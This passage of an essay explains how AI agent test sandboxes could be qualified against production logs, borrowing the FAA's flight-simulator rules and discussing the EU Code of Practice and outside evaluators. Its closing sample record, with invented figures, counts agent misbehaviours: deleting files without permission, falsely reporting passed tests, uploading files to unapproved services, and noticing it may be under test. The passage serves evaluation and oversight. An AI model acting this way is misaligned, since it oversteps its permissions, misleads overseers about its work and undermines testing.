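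A developer can use logs to estimate roughly how much they leave out. If the developer sorts N sessions into types of task, and N₁ of those types contain exactly one session, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next session belongs to an unseen type is N₁/N. For example, if a million sessions include 20,000 types that occur only once, the next session has about a 2% chance of being a new type. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the types, and it assumes that users' habits stay the same.

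Bounded claims are useful for decisions about common behaviour, such as whether an agent is ready to handle routine refunds, but they can't rule out a theft that might happen once in 10 million sessions. To guard against such rare events, a developer needs adversarial tests and limits on what the agent can do. The developer also needs a way to detect when a session leaves the declared bounds. A self-driving car can often detect that it has reached the edge of its map and stop, but an agent that receives a refund request in Chinese may carry on unless the developer has written a check for it.

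## Keeping a qualification valid, and who grants it

A bounded claim about a sandbox covers a stated period, so somebody has to decide how long the claim lasts and what would end it early. Under aviation's detailed rules, a flight simulator stays qualified only while its sponsor keeps testing it.

### Yearly tests, defects and modifications

Under the 2016 text of Part 60, the FAA requires the sponsor to run the objective tests every year, spread over at least four inspections. Someone must also do a short working check within the 24 hours before the simulator is used for training. The FAA normally does its own evaluation every 12 months, but it can allow up to 36 months if the sponsor's quality management justifies it. The evaluation takes about four hours. Inspectors repeat 8 to 15 tests from the master guide, then spend most of the time flying a sample of tasks. They can also arrive unannounced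 and watch any training that is under way.

Instructors and examiners who find a fault must log it at the end of the session. The sponsor normally has 30 days to repair a part that the qualification depends on, and nobody may use the simulator for a manoeuvre that needs the part until it is repaired. An AI sandbox with a broken browser tool could likewise stay in use for tasks that need no browser, as long as everyone who reads the results knows about the fault.

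A sponsor who wants to change how the simulator flies has to notify the FAA, describe the expected effect and repeat the affected tests. If the FAA has not responded after 21 days, the sponsor may put the modified simulator into use. A sponsor who learns of new or revised aircraft data must tell the FAA within 10 days and, within 45 days, supply either a schedule for adding the data to the simulator or a reason for leaving them out. AI developers could adopt this last rule almost unchanged. It would apply, for example, when a real payment service starts returning an error that the simulated one never produces.

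### Lost and interim qualification

A simulator automatically loses its qualification if the sponsor misses the required inspections, or loses the master guide and does not replace it within 30 days. It also does so if somebody moves it to a different location, "regardless of distance". The FAA then decides how much testing to repeat, from none to a full initial evaluation. Part 60 gives no reason for the rule about moving, but taking a simulator apart and reinstalling it could easily disturb something. The AI equivalent is copying a sandbox to another organisation's servers, where permissions, network speed and installed software may differ. The developer's test results may therefore no longer hold when an outside evaluator receives the sandbox.

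The FAA normally judges a simulator for its whole life by the standards in force when it first qualified, unless it loses its qualification for two years or more. This leniency is reasonable for aircraft, which don't get better at detecting simulation, but it would be a poor rule for AI sandboxes, because newer models can identify test transcripts that older ones could not.

Airlines need to train pilots on a new aircraft type before the manufacturer has finished its data package. The FAA can therefore grant *interim qualification* based on predicted data, if the manufacturer explains its prediction method and has checked the predictions against a limited set of flight tests. Interim qualification normally ends after two years. The sponsor must apply for ordinary qualification before then, and within 12 months of the final data's release.

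The developer of an unreleased AI model is in a similar position, with no logs of the new model, only evidence that the sandbox worked for its predecessor and perhaps results from a small live trial. Interim status would therefore suit the sandbox, but the interim period could be much shorter. Williams and colleagues checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against conversations from the second and third weeks after release, so a developer with enough users could replace the interim status within about a month.

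Two years would be longer than many models last. OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.1 conversations runs from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and its GPT-5.2 sample begins two days later. A model could be released and superseded between two yearly tests.

### Changes within one deployment

A model's rate of misbehaviour may change even if the model stays the same. In the week-by-week comparison by Williams and colleagues, the median category varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, while categories above the 75th percentile varied more between models.

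Some of this variation may have come from users and some from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt. If users changed, the evaluator needs newer conversations. If the system prompt changed, the evaluator has to discard the old production rates but may still be able to use the old conversations. The evaluator could separate the two causes by replaying conversations from different weeks with the same model, system prompt and sandbox, because any difference beyond chance would then come from the conversations.

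Chance may also explain some of the variation. The study's GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations over seven and a half weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates came from a sample of that size, a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about 2.7 times a week on average. The count would fall below half that average or rise above double it in about three weeks out of ten by chance alone.

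Williams and colleagues chose long sampling periods to cover more situations and reduce the effect of seasons, though they now lean towards using only recent conversations. Their GPT-5.2 sample was 6 to 15 weeks older than the GPT-5.4 conversations they used to check the forecasts, so it could have been more recent. But the case for recent conversations is tentative, because they haven't published a direct comparison of forecasts from short and long sampling periods, and the choice of conversations caused smaller errors than the simulated environment did.

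A short window also contains fewer cases. Checking a rate near 10 per 100,000 to within a factor of 1.5 requires about a million responses. A shop whose agent handles 20,000 sessions a week, each with one response to grade, would need a year to collect that many, and by then it would probably have changed the agent several times. It can use recent logs to check common behaviours, but for rare ones it may never have a log that is both recent and large enough.

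### Which changes should trigger a new comparison

The answer depends on which part of the evidence the change affects. A new model does not alter how a real file server responds to a command, for instance, so the open-loop tests of the simulated server still count. This is one possible set of rules:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | Same-model replay on the new model's own logs, with interim status until then |
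| New system prompt or other change to the harness | Closed-loop comparison, with production rates from after the change |
| New or altered tool | Open-loop tests of the tool, then closed-loop tests of behaviour that involves it |
| New language, country or group of customers | Tests of the simulated users, then a closed-loop comparison on the new group's sessions |
| Change to the sandbox or its servers | Tests of the affected parts, then a closed-loop comparison |
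| New grader | Regrading of both production and sandbox sessions |

Williams and colleagues also mention privacy updates, which can change the data available for replay. If a company stops keeping conversations from one group of users, its next comparison will cover a different population even if the agent hasn't changed.

A company that edits its system prompt every few days can't run a million responses each time. It could copy the FAA, which mixes frequent small checks with occasional full tests. After each edit, the company could replay perhaps 2,000 sessions, and repeat the full comparison if a common behaviour shifts. It would still need full comparisons on a fixed schedule, because so few sessions reveal almost nothing about rare behaviour.

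The safety and security commitments in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) include a similar list of triggers, but for updating a developer's whole risk assessment. A developer that signs the code must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, access to more tools, a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and a development that undermines the "external validity" of the tests. If the developer is deliberately changing a model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

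### Who checks the evidence

In US aviation, the sponsor prepares the evidence, and the FAA reviews it, witnesses tests and issues the Statement of Qualification. The FAA can impose a civil penalty for a deliberately false statement, and a simulator can lose its qualification even over an honest error if the FAA relied on that error.

No regulator, government institute or standards body appears to issue such a qualification for AI agents' test environments. The nearest equivalent is the EU's review of simulators for driverless vehicles.

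The EU code addresses the underlying question by requiring signatories to ensure external validity in the full evaluations they carry out before a release. Samwald and colleagues define external validity as tests being "suitably calibrated for results to be used as a proxy" for behaviour outside the test environment. The evaluations must also match how signatories expect people to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools and surrounding software.

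The code sets no tolerance, however, and does not require a comparison with deployment logs. Its examples of how to show external validity include documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. A developer could therefore record that its simulated browser differs from the real one without measuring how much this changes the model's behaviour. The code's rule on safety margins may do more, because the margin developers use when deciding whether a risk is acceptable must account for uncertainty in the assessment. The code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example. A developer whose sandbox has underestimated a behaviour by a factor of three ought to allow for that in its next assessment.

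The code's reach is also limited. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, and the European Commission considers its safety chapter relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. That chapter covers large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, so it would not normally apply to a bank's refund agent.

The AI Act, the law behind the code, is binding. Its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will do so a year later for models already on the market, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August 2026. These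 powers apply to models and their providers. If the Commission tested an agent in its own sandbox, it would still have to find out whether the sandbox resembled real use.

Government institutes test models too, but testing a model is different from qualifying the test environment. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, lists a test by the UK's AISI of an early version of an Anthropic model. It describes the validation method as "ablations of key environment factors", which means removing or changing parts of the environment to see whether the result depends on them. This can expose a fragile result, but it doesn't show which version of the environment is closest to deployment. AISI later came closer to qualification when it compared its test environment with its own Claude Code logs, but this was research on its own environment and did not lead to a formal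 finding.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published best practices for automated evaluations. The document mostly covers tests of what models can do and does not address how to build tests.

An outside evaluator could take on part of the FAA's role without a new regulator. The EU code already requires independent evaluators for many models, and defines independence as no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Such an evaluator could wait until the developer had frozen the sandbox, draw the log sessions at random, watch the replay on the developer's computers and take away only the counts. The developer could not then choose favourable sessions, and private conversations would not leave its computers. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer's logs were complete.

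### An example of a qualification record

The FAA requires sponsors to display the Statement of Qualification in or beside the simulator. A developer could similarly attach a one-page record to every score from a sandbox. The example below, with invented figures, is for a coding agent that a software company's own engineers use.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment | Sandbox 4.2, with real code in containers and simulated network services |
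| Agent | Model A, harness 7.1, system prompt of 1 October 2026 |
| Production logs | 80,000 random sessions from 5 October to 1 November 2026 |
| Sandbox runs | 80,000, with the same agent and tasks |
| Exclusions | Sessions without a full copy of the code; sessions that relied on redacted passwords; users outside the company |
| Rarest behaviour covered | About 40 cases per 100,000 sessions |
| Witness | Outside evaluator, who drew the sessions and agreed the tolerances beforehand |
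| Qualified use | Estimating the current agent's rates for behaviours that passed |
| Interim use | Comparing Model A with its successor, until 30 days after the successor's release |
| Issued | 16 November 2026 |
| Expires | 14 February 2027, or earlier if the model, system prompt, tools or servers change |

The second half of the page gives the test results. For behaviours, the result is the smallest factor within which the counts show the sandbox matches production, calculated with 90% intervals.

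| Test | Production / sandbox | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output and file changes for 5,000 logged commands | 99.4% match | At least 99% | Pass |
| Tool calls per session, area between distributions | 2.1 calls | 3 calls | Pass |
| Deletes files without permission | 160 / 176 cases | Factor of 1.5 | 1.32, pass |
| Falsely reports that tests passed | 240 / 228 cases | Factor of 1.5 | 1.23, pass |
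| Mentions that it may be in a test | 80 / 92 cases | Factor of 1.5 | 1.48, pass |
| Uploads files to an unapproved service | 48 / 20 cases | Factor of 1.5 | 3.7, **fail** |

The failure is probably the most useful result on the page. The sandbox produced fewer than half as many unapproved uploads as production did, perhaps because its simulated network blocks services that the real one allows. The company can still use the sandbox to study file deletion, but a low upload rate there would not be a reason to release a new model.

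The limit is about 40 per 100,000 because at that rate 80,000 sessions would contain 33 cases, the fewest that can show a match within a factor of 1.5.

The 90-day expiry is a guess, since nobody has published evidence for how long such a match lasts. The company could measure this by repeating the comparison on each month's logs, and shorten the period if the results drift.
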